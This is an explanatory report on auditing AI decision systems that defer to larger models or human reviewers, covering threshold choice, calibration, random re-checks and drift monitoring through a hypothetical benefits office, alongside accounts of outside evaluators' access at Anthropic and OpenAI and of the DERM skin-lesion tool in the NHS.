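Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. It requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and to be financially and operationally independent of it. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary of the company's post, reports that six METR staff get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions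 in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides whether something falls into a category, which gives the company more discretion than a fixed list suggests.

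OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and covers assessments by four outside organisations. One of them, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its terms in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce gets six weeks of access to a handful of models and to selected internal tests. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must also approve the staff who take part. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

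Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project at OpenAI, with six people for four months. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Such a condition matters for any audit that involves talking to staff. In a benefits office, it could keep the causes of many handover failures out of the published audit. If a reviewer told the auditor that a manager expects 200 files a day, the auditor could publish this only if the office confirmed it or the auditor could establish it from the logs.

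Mowshowitz and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) both note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that.

The Anthropic arrangement has already produced a dispute over redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from it, a much wider right than the narrow categories announced in October. METR disclosed that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A House of Commons committee then asked for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December in a letter by White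 (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, in which White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day in a reply with the same title. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and argued that a reason to withhold material from the public is no reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee.

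Byrne's argument is strong. A benefits office can avoid the dispute by naming in the audit contract who will receive the unredacted report, which could be an ombudsman or the ministry's own audit body. The contract should also list the permitted redactions, such as applicants' personal data and the signals used to detect fraud, and let someone other than the office rule on doubtful cases.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the commentator Gyges (2026) doubts that voluntary arrangements of this kind can work at all. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. In Gyges's view, METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. The October terms, which came a month after the piece, do not address the point about revocation. An ordinary audit contract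 can partly address it by setting a minimum period of access and letting the auditor announce if the office ends that access early.

### What to record for each decision

The office needs one record per application, written when the decision is made and updated if the applicant appeals. This invented example shows a complete one:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | Application 48213 for housing benefit, received 2 March 2026 at 09:58: form and three bank statements, stored unchanged |
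| Versions | Form reader 2.1, small model 3.4, large model 5.0 with the instructions of 12 January, deferral rule 7 |
| Scores | Small model: grant, confidence 0.64. Large model: refuse, confidence 0.71 |
| Thresholds in force | Small model 0.90, large model 0.85 |
| Route | Small model, large model, reviewer; both scores below threshold; no fallback used |
| Waiting time | Entered the queue on 2 March at 10:04; reviewer opened it on 16 March at 14:10 |
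| Reviewer | R-17, trained in housing claims, 31st file that day |
| Time spent | File open for 4 minutes |
| What the reviewer saw | The form, the large model's draft refusal and its reason ("income over limit"); neither the bank statements nor the scores |
| Outcome | Refused on 16 March at 14:14, income over limit |
| Appeal | Lodged 7 April; succeeded 12 May because the bank statements showed an income under the limit |

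The appeal established that the office should have granted the claim. The small model had the right answer, so this was a needless deferral that led to a worse decision, although any sensible rule would have deferred an answer with a confidence of 0.64. The large model's draft was wrong, so the model was right to defer to the reviewer. The second step was a handover failure because the reviewer followed the draft.

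The record also shows that the review software never displayed the bank statements, which is probably what caused the error. Without the entry for what the reviewer saw, carelessness would be the obvious explanation, because R-17 spent four minutes on a difficult file. Retraining R-17 would leave the software fault in place for every other reviewer.

The record should contain the threshold that applied to the case, because a link to the current settings may show a different one when someone opens the file a year later. The time a file stays open is only a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer may be on the phone or may have read the papers beforehand. When a model settles a case alone, the later fields stay empty, but the scores and versions matter just as much. Records have to be kept for at least the AI Act's six-month minimum, and longer if appeals are not over by then.

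Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, proposes five properties that make a system of this kind reviewable:

- **Traceability:** a reviewer can identify the model version, data, results and threshold policy.
- **Replayability:** a reviewer can rerun the evaluation from stored commands, settings, model outputs and correct answers.
- **Threshold reconstructability:** the stored thresholds and fallbacks are enough to work out the routing rule.
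- **Calibration observability:** the developer reports how well confidence matches accuracy instead of assuming that it does.
- **Policy separability:** the documentation keeps the model's probabilities apart from the thresholds that people chose.

Recording confidence scores and thresholds separately is especially useful in a cascade. If coverage jumps in June, an auditor can tell whether the model became more confident or someone lowered the threshold. The auditor can also use the stored scores to calculate how many applications a different threshold would have deferred.

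Chandrasekaran works for a vendor, Simple Machine Mind, and the paper presents its own model, so the list is a supplier's proposal, not an independent standard. The evaluation used sentence pairs, mostly from public research datasets, rather than any organisation's real decisions. The paper also shows how hard the properties are to meet. It gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the same validation data as 0.034 in one place and 0.041 in another, apparently because the two calculations group the scores differently. An office that reports calibration should therefore record how it calculated the figure. The final data files have no column for the source, so a reviewer can't trace every example.

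The record Chandrasekaran describes for each prediction contains the input's identifier, the model and its version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final route. It doesn't cover human review, so an office that adopted it unchanged could investigate missed deferrals but would know almost nothing about what happened in its reviewers' queue.

### When another company holds the evidence

The benefits office may owe an applicant an explanation but lack the information to write one. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes this as a common gap in AI-assisted decisions. The software provider, the cloud service and the company that trained the underlying model may each have part of the evidence. Organisations that connect such services to their own systems often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents and thresholds that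 shaped the result. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a system that the office tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

Suppose an applicant challenges a refusal from March. The office has the form and the decision, but the provider replaced the model in May and kept no confidence scores. The office can run the form through the new model, which may well grant the claim, but that won't show why the old model refused it. The office also can't tell how confident the old model was or whether a fallback issued the refusal.

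Before signing the purchase contract, the office should require the provider to return the score and exact model version with every answer, announce updates in advance, and keep old versions available for as long as applicants can appeal. A small office may lack the bargaining power to make a large provider keep old versions. It can still save everything it receives when each decision is made, which is enough to reconstruct the route even if nobody can run the old model again.

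### Releasing the system in stages

The first audit should take place while people still check the system's work. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a pilot, separate from the Doctronic pilot for renewing prescriptions, in which a Nolla Health system issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and supervision loosens as the number of patients grows.

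For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription, so coverage is zero and the physician can stop a mistake before it reaches a patient. Automation bias probably inflates the rate at which the physician agrees with the system. A fairer test would have a second physician choose a treatment for at least some patients without seeing the system's proposal. Even if all 100 prescriptions were correct, the true error rate could still be nearly 3%.

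Up to the 500th patient, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews each decision afterwards. A wrong prescription can now reach a patient before the physician reviews it. This stage is the most informative for measuring missed deferrals because there is a physician's verdict on every case the system handled alone.

After that, a physician checks a weekly sample of prescriptions. Most prescriptions get no second check, so an uncommon error may continue for weeks before an example appears in the sample.

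The benefits office could follow this sequence but would need different numbers. Its small model decides about 280 applications per working day, so it would pass the 500th case before the end of the second day, long before the first appeal arrived. Reviewers also couldn't approve everything for several months, because they have time for only 10,000 files a year. The office could instead give the small model 20 applications a day for the first three months, with an officer approving each decision, and handle the rest as it did before.

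Moving to the next stage should depend on results as well as the number of cases. Forty errors in 500 cases are a reason to go back a stage. Before the release, the office should write down who can order a return to full review and what error rate is acceptable, so that disappointing results don't influence the choice of rate.

### When to audit again

An audit describes the cascade as it was on the day of the test. Apart from the yearly check, the office should test again after any of these changes:

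- a new version of any model, including an update that the supplier made without notice
- new instructions to a model, or a new correction of its confidence scores
- a moved threshold, in either direction
- a new fallback, or a new limit on the queue
- changes to the reviewers' screen, training, staffing or targets
- a new application form or a change in the benefit rules
- a shift in who applies, or in coverage, that no one can explain
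- a rise in successful appeals

Threshold changes are the easiest to overlook, because a manager can make one in a settings page without touching the model. Chandrasekaran recommends checking calibration again whenever a threshold changes. Suppose the office lowers the small model's threshold from 0.90 to 0.80, so that it decides 8,000 more applications a year instead of passing them to the large model. If its confidence on these applications averages 0.85 and is well calibrated, about 1,200 of the answers would be wrong, nearly as many as the 1,400 it gets wrong now. The large model would have got some of them wrong too, so the net harm is smaller, but the previous auditors had no reason to measure it. If the scores between 0.80 and 0.90 are overconfident, the harm is larger.

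Raising the threshold also needs a test, even though it looks safer. If the small model passes 9,000 more applications a year to the large model, and the large model defers a third of them, as it does now, the reviewers receive 3,000 extra files. That is 30% more work for the same people, which could lengthen the queue or shorten the time they spend on each file.

Most of these changes do not require a full audit. The office can usually retest just the stage that changed and every stage after it, since a change at one stage alters the cases that later stages receive. A change that affects who applies or how the forms are read requires retesting the whole cascade.

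## Testing the decisions the system makes alone

In the hypothetical benefits office, the small model settles 70,000 applications a year with no further review. An auditor needs to find out how often these decisions are wrong and whether 0.90 is a sensible confidence threshold. Both require applications whose correct answers are known. The first steps below assume that the office has a large set of these, but getting them is the hardest part of the test because the cascade's ordinary records rarely include the correct answer for a case that a model settled alone.

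### Accuracy against coverage

An accuracy-coverage curve plots selective accuracy against coverage for every possible threshold. For a single stage, coverage means the share of cases that the stage would decide itself. If c(X) is the confidence score for case X and t is the threshold, then:

$$\text{coverage}(t) = P(c(X) \ge t), \qquad \text{selective accuracy}(t) = P(\text{correct} \mid c(X) \ge t)$$

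Four points on the curve for the office's small model, all invented, look like this:

| Threshold | Applications decided | Wrong decisions | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 8,000 | 92.0% |
| 0.80 | 78,000 | 2,600 | 96.7% |
| 0.90 | 70,000 | 1,400 | 98.0% |
| 0.95 | 61,000 | 770 | 98.7% |

Comparing neighbouring rows and checking the error rate of the cases between them is safer than the usual way of choosing a threshold, which is to take the lowest one that reaches a minimum acceptable accuracy. An office that wanted 96.5% accuracy would usually choose 0.80. Moving from 0.90 to 0.80 lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points, but 15% of the decisions this adds are wrong.

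Whether 15% is too high depends on how well the next decider would do. Shaikh derives a threshold for the moment when the small model has finished its answer. The system should escalate if the confidence is below

$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

where q is the chance that the stronger model is right, γ is the cost of asking it and L is the cost of a wrong answer. Suppose the large model would be right on 94% of borderline applications and asking it costs 4% as much as an error. The threshold is then 0.90. If the large model would be right on only 88% of them, the threshold drops to 0.84.

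This formula uses the same q for every case, whereas learning to defer accounts for how well the receiver does on each one. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) caution in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* that simple score-based rules can fail when the receiver is a specialist. If the large model handles housing claims well but is poor with self-employed income, a single threshold will send it both kinds of case.

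Sometimes no threshold on the curve is useful. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, sorted 10,000 hospital stays into care pathways and measured accuracy at several thresholds. Without a threshold, 34.8% of the assignments were correct. At 0.6, accuracy rose to 86.4%, but coverage fell to 8%. At 0.95, accuracy was 98.6% and coverage 0.9%. A hospital that required 98% accuracy could therefore automate fewer than one case in a hundred. The 98.6% figure is also based on only about 90 stays, so one more error would have lowered it by about one percentage point.

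### Calibration near the threshold

To measure calibration, the auditor sorts the cases into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with the share of correct answers. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\right|$$

In the table above, 9,000 applications score between 0.90 and 0.95, and 630 of those decisions are wrong. If their average confidence is 0.93, the band is perfectly calibrated. If only 85% of the decisions were right, the band would contain 1,350 errors, more than twice as many, but it would add just 0.007 to the overall calibration error because it holds only 9% of the applications. A vendor could therefore report a very low overall error for a model that is badly overconfident where the office relies on it.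 The auditor should ask for the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band and examine the bands just above the threshold most closely.

Shaikh proves a limit on how much worse an escalation rule can perform than the ideal rule, and the limit depends on how far the scores are from being calibrated. It is therefore usually better to improve the scores before refining the rule. But calibration alone is not enough. A model that gave every application a confidence of 0.92 and was right on 92% of them would be perfectly calibrated, yet no threshold could separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

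Fanconi and van der Schaar tested whether their scores could make this separation. They measured how much accuracy the cascade gained per unit of extra computing and compared it with the gain from replacing the small model with the large one. In their best method, the large model checked the small one's answers. On the easier set of school-science questions, this cascade gained 118% more accuracy per unit of extra computing than replacement did (standard error 16 points), and on the harder set it gained 38% more (standard error 14). On the two medical sets the differences were 6% and −4% (standard errors 10 and 9), neither detectably different from zero. When the small model checked its own answers by the same method, the cascade had no detectable advantage on any of the four sets.

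All of these scores were calibrated in the same way. The likely explanation is that the larger model could detect wrong answers about school science but not about medicine. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, so the medical result is weak evidence about current models. Still, because the money a cascade saves on easy material may disappear on harder material, the office has good reason to repeat the test on its own applications.

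### When a higher threshold makes things worse

Raising a threshold should improve selective accuracy, but it doesn't always. Doku's theorem gives the exact condition. Suppose the threshold moves up from t₁ to t₂, and let w be the share of the cases above t₁ that are also above t₂. Then:

$$SA(t_1) = w \cdot SA(t_2) + (1-w) \cdot A(t_1,t_2)$$

SA is selective accuracy, and A(t₁,t₂) is the accuracy on the slice of cases removed by raising the threshold from t₁ to t₂. Selective accuracy falls if the system was more accurate on the removed slice than on the remaining cases. So raising the threshold never lowers selective accuracy if, and only if, the system is no more accurate on any slice than on the cases above it.

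An auditor can check this by sorting cases with known answers into bands by score and looking for a reversal. Doku found one in advertising data, where the score was meant to predict which users would buy something. When the score used hand-picked weights, 9.3% of the low-confidence group bought something, compared with 6.9% of the middle group. A regression fitted to the same inputs put the groups in the right order, with purchase rates of 4.8%, 7.6% and 14.5% from low to high, so the fault in that case lay in how someone had built the score.

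Other reversals are harder to repair. Doku distinguishes uncertainty from missing data, such as a new customer with no history, from uncertainty about changed circumstances. An experiment with 100,000 film ratings shows the difference. A model predicted each rating, and its confidence depended on how many ratings it already had for that user and film. For new users, dropping the least confident quarter of the predictions steadily cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. When the model learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, dropping the least confident 10% cut the error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than keeping every prediction.

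The differences are small and come from one data set, but the mechanism is plausible for a benefits office. Suppose the rules on childcare costs change in April. The small model has seen thousands of applications from single parents, so it is very confident about them, but it is now wrong about many. The rarer applications it defers may be ones the new rules don't affect. Confidence based on past data can't reveal this problem. The film experiment had better results when the uncertainty score was the disagreement among five copies of the model trained from different random starts. The error fell from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small rise along the way.

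Training a separate program to spot unusual cases does not avoid the problem. Doku trained such detectors on the largest errors in the film data. A detector ranked a true exception above an ordinary case about 71% of the time on the training data, but between 61% and 62% of the time on new data, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Methods that guarantee an error rate

A threshold read off a curve carries no guarantee about the next case. Conformal methods provide one by allowing for chance when choosing the threshold. Doku's review of the field covers two that suit a cascade, Learn then Test (2021) and conformal risk control (2024), both by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

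For conformal risk control, the office takes n applications with known answers. At each candidate threshold, it counts the applications that the small model would decide alone and get wrong. This count can only fall as the threshold rises. The office then picks the lowest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where α is the highest error rate it will accept. The added 1 treats the next, unseen application as if it were an error. With 1,999 applications and α at 1.5%, the office can accept up to 29 errors, because 30 divided by 2,000 is exactly 1.5%. On average over repeated draws of the 1,999, the chance that the next application gets a wrong decision from the small model is then at most 1.5%.

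That 1.5% is a share of all applications, including those the small model passes on. If the model decides 70% of them, up to 2.1% of its own decisions may be wrong, and if it decides only 30%, up to 5% may be. An auditor should therefore check what a guaranteed error rate is a percentage of. Learn then Test can limit the error rate among the decided cases directly. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it keeps only the thresholds for which the data reject that hypothesis. The office chooses the confidence level, say 95%, and the method applies a stricter standard when it tests several thresholds at once.

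Both guarantees assume that the known cases and the new ones are like draws from the same well-shuffled pack. The April rule change breaks this assumption, and so does taking the known cases only from appeals. The guarantees are also averages, so they can hold for the office as a whole while one group of applicants fares much worse.

Researchers have developed versions for changing conditions that recalibrate as new correct answers come in. They can restore the promised rate, but Doku argues that moving the threshold doesn't help if the score measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. The office might then meet its limit only by deferring nearly everything. These versions also need a steady supply of correct answers, which most cascades don't produce.

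### Mistakes that leave no trace

The office normally learns the right answer only when a person reviews the case. Its reviewers decide 10,000 applications a year, leaving 90,000 without a human decision. Appeals reveal some of the errors among these, but the sample is skewed. Some people who are wrongly refused will appeal, but people who are wrongly paid have no reason to, and people who are underpaid may never notice.

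Suppose a redesigned form asks for weekly income in the box that used to hold monthly income. The small model treats £400 a week as £400 a month and wrongly grants 2,000 applications with a confidence of 0.97. None of these applications goes to a reviewer, and no applicant complains. The office's dashboard shows steady coverage and unchanged reviewers' results.

A cascade that tunes itself on deferred cases has the same blind spot. Fanconi and van der Schaar's system adds a case to its training data only when it has called the human expert. With a threshold of 0.90, such a system can learn how the model performs at 0.85 but not at 0.95. It can therefore find that the model does better than expected below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it, but not that the model does worse than expected above it, which would be a reason to raise it. Each time the threshold goes down, fewer cases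 reach a person and the system has less data to learn from. The benefits office has even less evidence, because its reviewers see only the applications that the large model also deferred.

The loss function printed in the paper makes this worse because it treats the model's calibrated confidence as the chance that an answer is correct. Each of the 2,000 wrong grants would therefore count as 97% of a correct decision. Refitting the calibration on such cases would expose the error, but the system never stores them. The experiments could not reveal this weakness because their questions came from fixed sets and did not change over time.

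A random audit sample solves the problem because it selects cases regardless of the model's confidence. If experts re-check one in fifty of the small model's decisions, they will see about 40 of the 2,000 wrong grants. The office can use the same cases to tune its thresholds, provided it counts each one fifty times to make up for the 49 it did not check. The experts must decide from the original documents without seeing the model's answer, or automation bias will hide some of the errors. The office also has to correct the wrong decisions it finds, because each one affects an applicant.

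### How many cases to re-check

The office wants to show that the small model is wrong in under 3% of the cases it decides. Experts re-check 600 of those decisions, chosen at random, and find 12 errors, or 2%. This result does not establish the claim, although the claim may well be true. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of 600 would still contain 12 errors or fewer about 9% of the time. The one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the sample, is about 3.2%.

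With 30 errors in 1,500, the observed rate is again 2%, but the upper bound is about 2.7%, so the claim stands. If the true rate were 3%, a sample of this size would contain 30 or fewer errors only about 1% of the time.

| Cases re-checked | Errors | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Under 3% shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 3.2% | No |
| 1,500 | 30 | 2.0% | 2.7% | Yes |

The office should do this calculation before it draws the sample. To pass with 600 cases, it would have to find 10 errors or fewer. A model with a true error rate of 2% would pass only about one time in three. With 1,500 cases the limit is 33 errors, and the same model would pass about three times in four. For a 90% chance of passing, the office would need more than 2,000 cases. At 20 minutes each, 1,500 re-checks take 500 hours, a little under a third of one officer's working year.

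The sample has to come from the small model's own decisions, because a random 1,500 from all applications would include only about 1,050 of them. The office should also fix the sample size in advance. If it tests 600 cases, fails, adds another 900 and tests again, it gets two chances to pass, and the risk of a false pass rises above 5%. The experts' mistakes also matter when the error rate is this low. If they are wrong on one case in a hundred, up to half of the apparent errors could be their own, so a second expert should look at every case where the first disagrees with the model.

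To find the missed deferrals, the auditor runs the 30 wrong cases through the large model. If it gets 18 of them right, missed deferrals make up 1.2% of the sample, which implies about 840 a year. The large model would have made the other 12 errors too.

### DERM in the National Health Service

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, is one of the few systems allowed to close cases alone that have published figures. Hospital staff photograph a suspicious mole or patch of skin through a magnifying lens, and DERM labels it. If the label is benign, the patient can leave the urgent cancer pathway with advice to keep watching the spot. Otherwise a dermatologist reviews the pictures. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital (2025) announced in March that it was using DERM to identify benign lesions without review by its dermatology team. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*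 estimates that DERM could discharge around 30% of cases.

The fullest analysis is in NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), written by the consultancy Edge Health. It covers 33,693 lesions from ten hospital pathways. Its main measure is the negative predictive value, the share of lesions labelled "not melanoma" that were not melanoma. DERM reached 99.8%. For comparison, Edge Health pooled two studies of dermatologists whose cases included a similar share of melanomas and got 98.9%. From this it derived a safety floor of 99%.

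These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because only 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas. A tool that labelled every lesion benign would score 97.5%. The figure also isn't quite the selective accuracy of DERM's discharges. Of the 59 melanomas that DERM didn't label as melanoma, 19 went to a dermatologist anyway because DERM flagged them as other suspicious lesions. The other 40 are the potential missed deferrals. If DERM marked about 30% of the lesions for discharge, those 40 would be roughly 0.4% of its discharges, twice the rate implied by the headline figure.

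Much of the argument about DERM concerns missing data. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) studied 14,500 cases at two hospitals and concluded that the evidence was good enough to drop the second read, in which a dermatologist checks each proposed discharge. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) disagreed in a commentary, pointing out that DERM had assessed only 75% of the cases and that some of the analysis left out patients who were still waiting for a diagnosis.

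Anderson and colleagues also noticed that recorded cancers fell after the company updated the software, from 15.9% to 8.0% of cases at one hospital and from 15.5% to 9.7% at the other. A software update can't change how many patients have cancer, and they suspected that many later patients had not yet had a biopsy or its result, so their cancers were missing from the count. This weakens the paper's most reassuring result, that none of the 1,783 patients whom the updated version marked for discharge had cancer. In *Response*, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) defended data from routine use as a way to assess a tool outside the constraints of traditional studies, and pointed to evidence that medical AI can perform worse in practice than in trials.

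*Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a newer study by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, addresses part of the problem. It covers 116,419 lesions from December 2023 to November 2025. A dermatologist gave every lesion a second read, so even the discharged cases could be checked against a dermatologist's opinion. The negative predictive value was 99.9% for melanoma and 99.5% for all skin cancers. But 22.5% of the lesions had no known outcome, the study treated the dermatologist's opinion as the correct diagnosis for benign lesions without a biopsy, and every author works for Skin Analytics.

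Once a hospital drops the second read, it no longer gets the answers it needs to check the tool's decisions on discharged patients. A summary of a conference abstract, Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas's *AI03 Steps Towards Safely Deploying the World's First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, reports a sensitivity (the share of cancers the tool catches) of 97.3% over 10,737 cases at a service that went autonomous in December 2024. Without an audit of discharged patients, a missed cancer enters that calculation only if the patient comes back. In NHS England's data, 24 lesions were seen again an average of 16 months after DERM had assessed them and a dermatologist had discharged the patient. Eleven were cancers, though some may have developed in the meantime.

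NICE advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence, with regular monitoring and a second read for people with black or brown skin. It cites an estimate that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, and notes that second readers in the two-hospital study overturned 40% to 50% of the proposed discharges. That disagreement rate can't serve as an error rate, because the readers may simply have been more cautious. In its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), NICE asks for data on DERM both with and without the second read. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged.

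NHS England's analysis also contains a worked design for a random audit. At each check, dermatologists would review 660 lesions that DERM had marked as benign, as if DERM had flagged them as high-risk. The analysts simulated a sudden drop in the negative predictive value from 99.8% and worked out how many days, on average, the audit would take to detect it:

| Interval between checks | Fall to 98% | Fall to 97% | Fall to 96% |
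|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 109 | 48 | 45 |
| 4 months | 174 | 74 | 64 |
| 6 months | 280 | 152 | 122 |

There were almost no false alarms, but the design is too lenient. With 2.5% melanomas, discharging lesions at random gives 97.5%, so a fall to 97% or 96% would need a tool that was worse than chance or a rise in melanoma among the patients. Only the fall to 98% is a realistic failure. The test also raises an alarm only when it is nearly certain that the value is below 99%, which takes at least 13 missed melanomas among the 660. At DERM's reported performance, one or two would be normal. If the hospital instead required 95% confidence that the value was above 99%, the limit would be two. A result between 3 and 12 would not show that the value is above or below 99%, so someone has to decide beforehand whether the tool would keep running.

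### Monitoring for drift and knowing when to stop

The benefits office needs to check for drift, a gradual or sudden change in the cases or in how well the model handles them. Some signs, such as coverage, average confidence and the mix of claims, take almost no effort to monitor. The office can also run the large model on a random share of the small model's decisions and track how often the two disagree. A jump in any of these is a reason to investigate. None of them measures the error rate, and the misread incomes might not change any of them if both models made the same mistake.

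For the error rate, the office has experts re-check 300 random small-model decisions a month. At the usual 2%, they should find about six errors. The office writes down its stopping rule before the first sample:

| Errors found | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 to 14 in one month's 300 | The threshold rises to 0.95 while experts re-check another 300 |
| 15 or more in one month's 300 | The small model stops deciding alone that day |
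| 37 or more in the last three months' 900 | The small model stops deciding alone that day |

If nothing has changed, chance alone will trigger the first line about once in two years and the second less than once in fifty years. Thirty-seven is the smallest number of errors in 900 that shows, with 95% confidence, a rate above 3%. This test catches slow deterioration that no single month would reveal.

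Suppose the deferral rule starts picking cases at random, as in the earlier example of a faulty update, and the small model's error rate rises to 8%. The first monthly sample after the fault will have a 98% chance of triggering a stop, and by then about 350 extra people will have received wrong decisions. If the error rate only doubles to 4%, the office will typically need about three months to notice, and the number of extra wrong decisions will again be about 350. A larger sample would shorten the delay, and the office can weigh the experts' time against the number of extra wrong decisions.

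Stopping the small model moves about 280 applications a working day to the large model. If the large model passed just one in ten of those to reviewers, they would get 68 files a day instead of the current 40. The office should test this fallback before it needs it, because managers will hesitate to obey a stopping rule that halts the office's work.

The small model can restart once it has passed a fresh test on 1,500 applications with no more than 33 errors. During the test, the large model decides the applications, and the small model's answers have no effect on the outcome. The office also has to re-check the decisions the small model made between the last acceptable sample and the stop. The small model decides about 5,800 files a month, more than half of what the reviewers handle in a year.

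## Testing what happens when a case is handed over

The benefits office's reviewers handle 10,000 applications a year and get 12% of them wrong. To judge whether deferral helps, an auditor has to find out how the large model would have done on the same applications.

*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) treats deferral as a treatment whose causal effect can be estimated, much like a drug's. Every case has two possible results, the reviewer's and the model's, and the effect of deferring it is the difference between them. An auditor can learn more about this effect when the model's answers to the deferred cases are available.

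### Comparing the two answers case by case

The office's large model drafts a decision on every application it passes on, so both answers exist for all 10,000. Once independent experts have established the correct decisions, the average effect of deferral is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(H_i - M_i)$$

where n is the number of deferred cases, H is 1 if the reviewer decided the case correctly and 0 if not, and M is the same for the model.

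In the invented office, the large model would have been wrong on 25% of the deferred applications:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 7,250 | 250 | 7,500 |
| **Model wrong** | 1,550 | 950 | 2,500 |
| **Total** | 8,800 | 1,200 | 10,000 |

Deferral corrects 1,550 errors and introduces 250, so it prevents a net 1,300 errors, or 13 for every 100 deferred applications. The 950 applications that both got wrong are handover failures, and changing the threshold would not fix them.

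Most research on deferral instead reports the accuracy of the whole system minus the accuracy of the model alone. For the office, that is 96.4% minus 95.1%, or 1.3 points. Palomba and colleagues prove that this figure equals the effect per deferred case multiplied by the share of cases deferred, here 13 points times 10%. It therefore understates what reviewers contribute to each file they see, and makes it hard to compare offices that defer different shares of their cases. An auditor who has only the two accuracy figures and the share deferred can use this relationship to work out the effect per deferred case.

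Experts need to decide only a random 400 of the 10,000 applications again. The estimate would then typically fall within four points of 13, which is enough to show that deferral helps on average.

The average can hide a problem at the margin. Suppose 1,500 of the deferred applications have a confidence between 0.80 and 0.85, just under the large model's threshold. The model would have been wrong on only 8% of these, or 120. The reviewers get their usual 12% wrong, or 180, so handing these applications over adds 60 errors. On the other 8,500, deferral averts 1,360. Lowering the large model's threshold to 0.80 would remove the 60 errors and cut the reviewers' workload by 15%. (A calibrated model would be wrong on about 17% of answers in this band, so the large model is underconfident here.)

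### When the model's answers are missing

A provider may refuse to hand over answers that its system never issued. Palomba and colleagues also mention models that are costly to run or would disclose sensitive data. In these cases, an auditor can use regression discontinuity, a method economists use to evaluate policies with a sharp cut-off.

An application with a confidence of 0.849 goes to a reviewer, while one with 0.851 stays with the large model. The two are otherwise nearly alike, so a sudden change in accuracy at 0.85 must come from the change of decider. If K is a score that rises as a case becomes more suitable for deferral, κ is the threshold and T is 1 when the final decision is right, the effect at the threshold is

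$$\tau = \lim_{k \to \kappa^+} E[T \mid K=k] \; - \; \lim_{k \to \kappa^-} E[T \mid K=k]$$

The auditor fits a line to the results on each side of the threshold and measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. In the office, 92% of decisions are right just on the model's side of the threshold and 88% are right just on the reviewers' side, so deferral lowers accuracy there by four percentage points. This matches the earlier result, and the auditor didn't need any of the withheld drafts to get it.

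The method assumes continuity, meaning that if the same decider handled cases on both sides of the threshold, that decider's accuracy would not jump there. This is plausible for the model but less certain for people. A reviewer who knows that a case was difficult for the system may try harder, and the gap in accuracy would then partly reflect that extra effort. Palomba and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which telling people about the deferral changed their accuracy.

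No test can prove continuity, but three checks can expose a failure:

- **Bunching.** The number of applications should change smoothly across 0.85. A pile-up just above it could mean that staff re-enter forms until the model accepts them.
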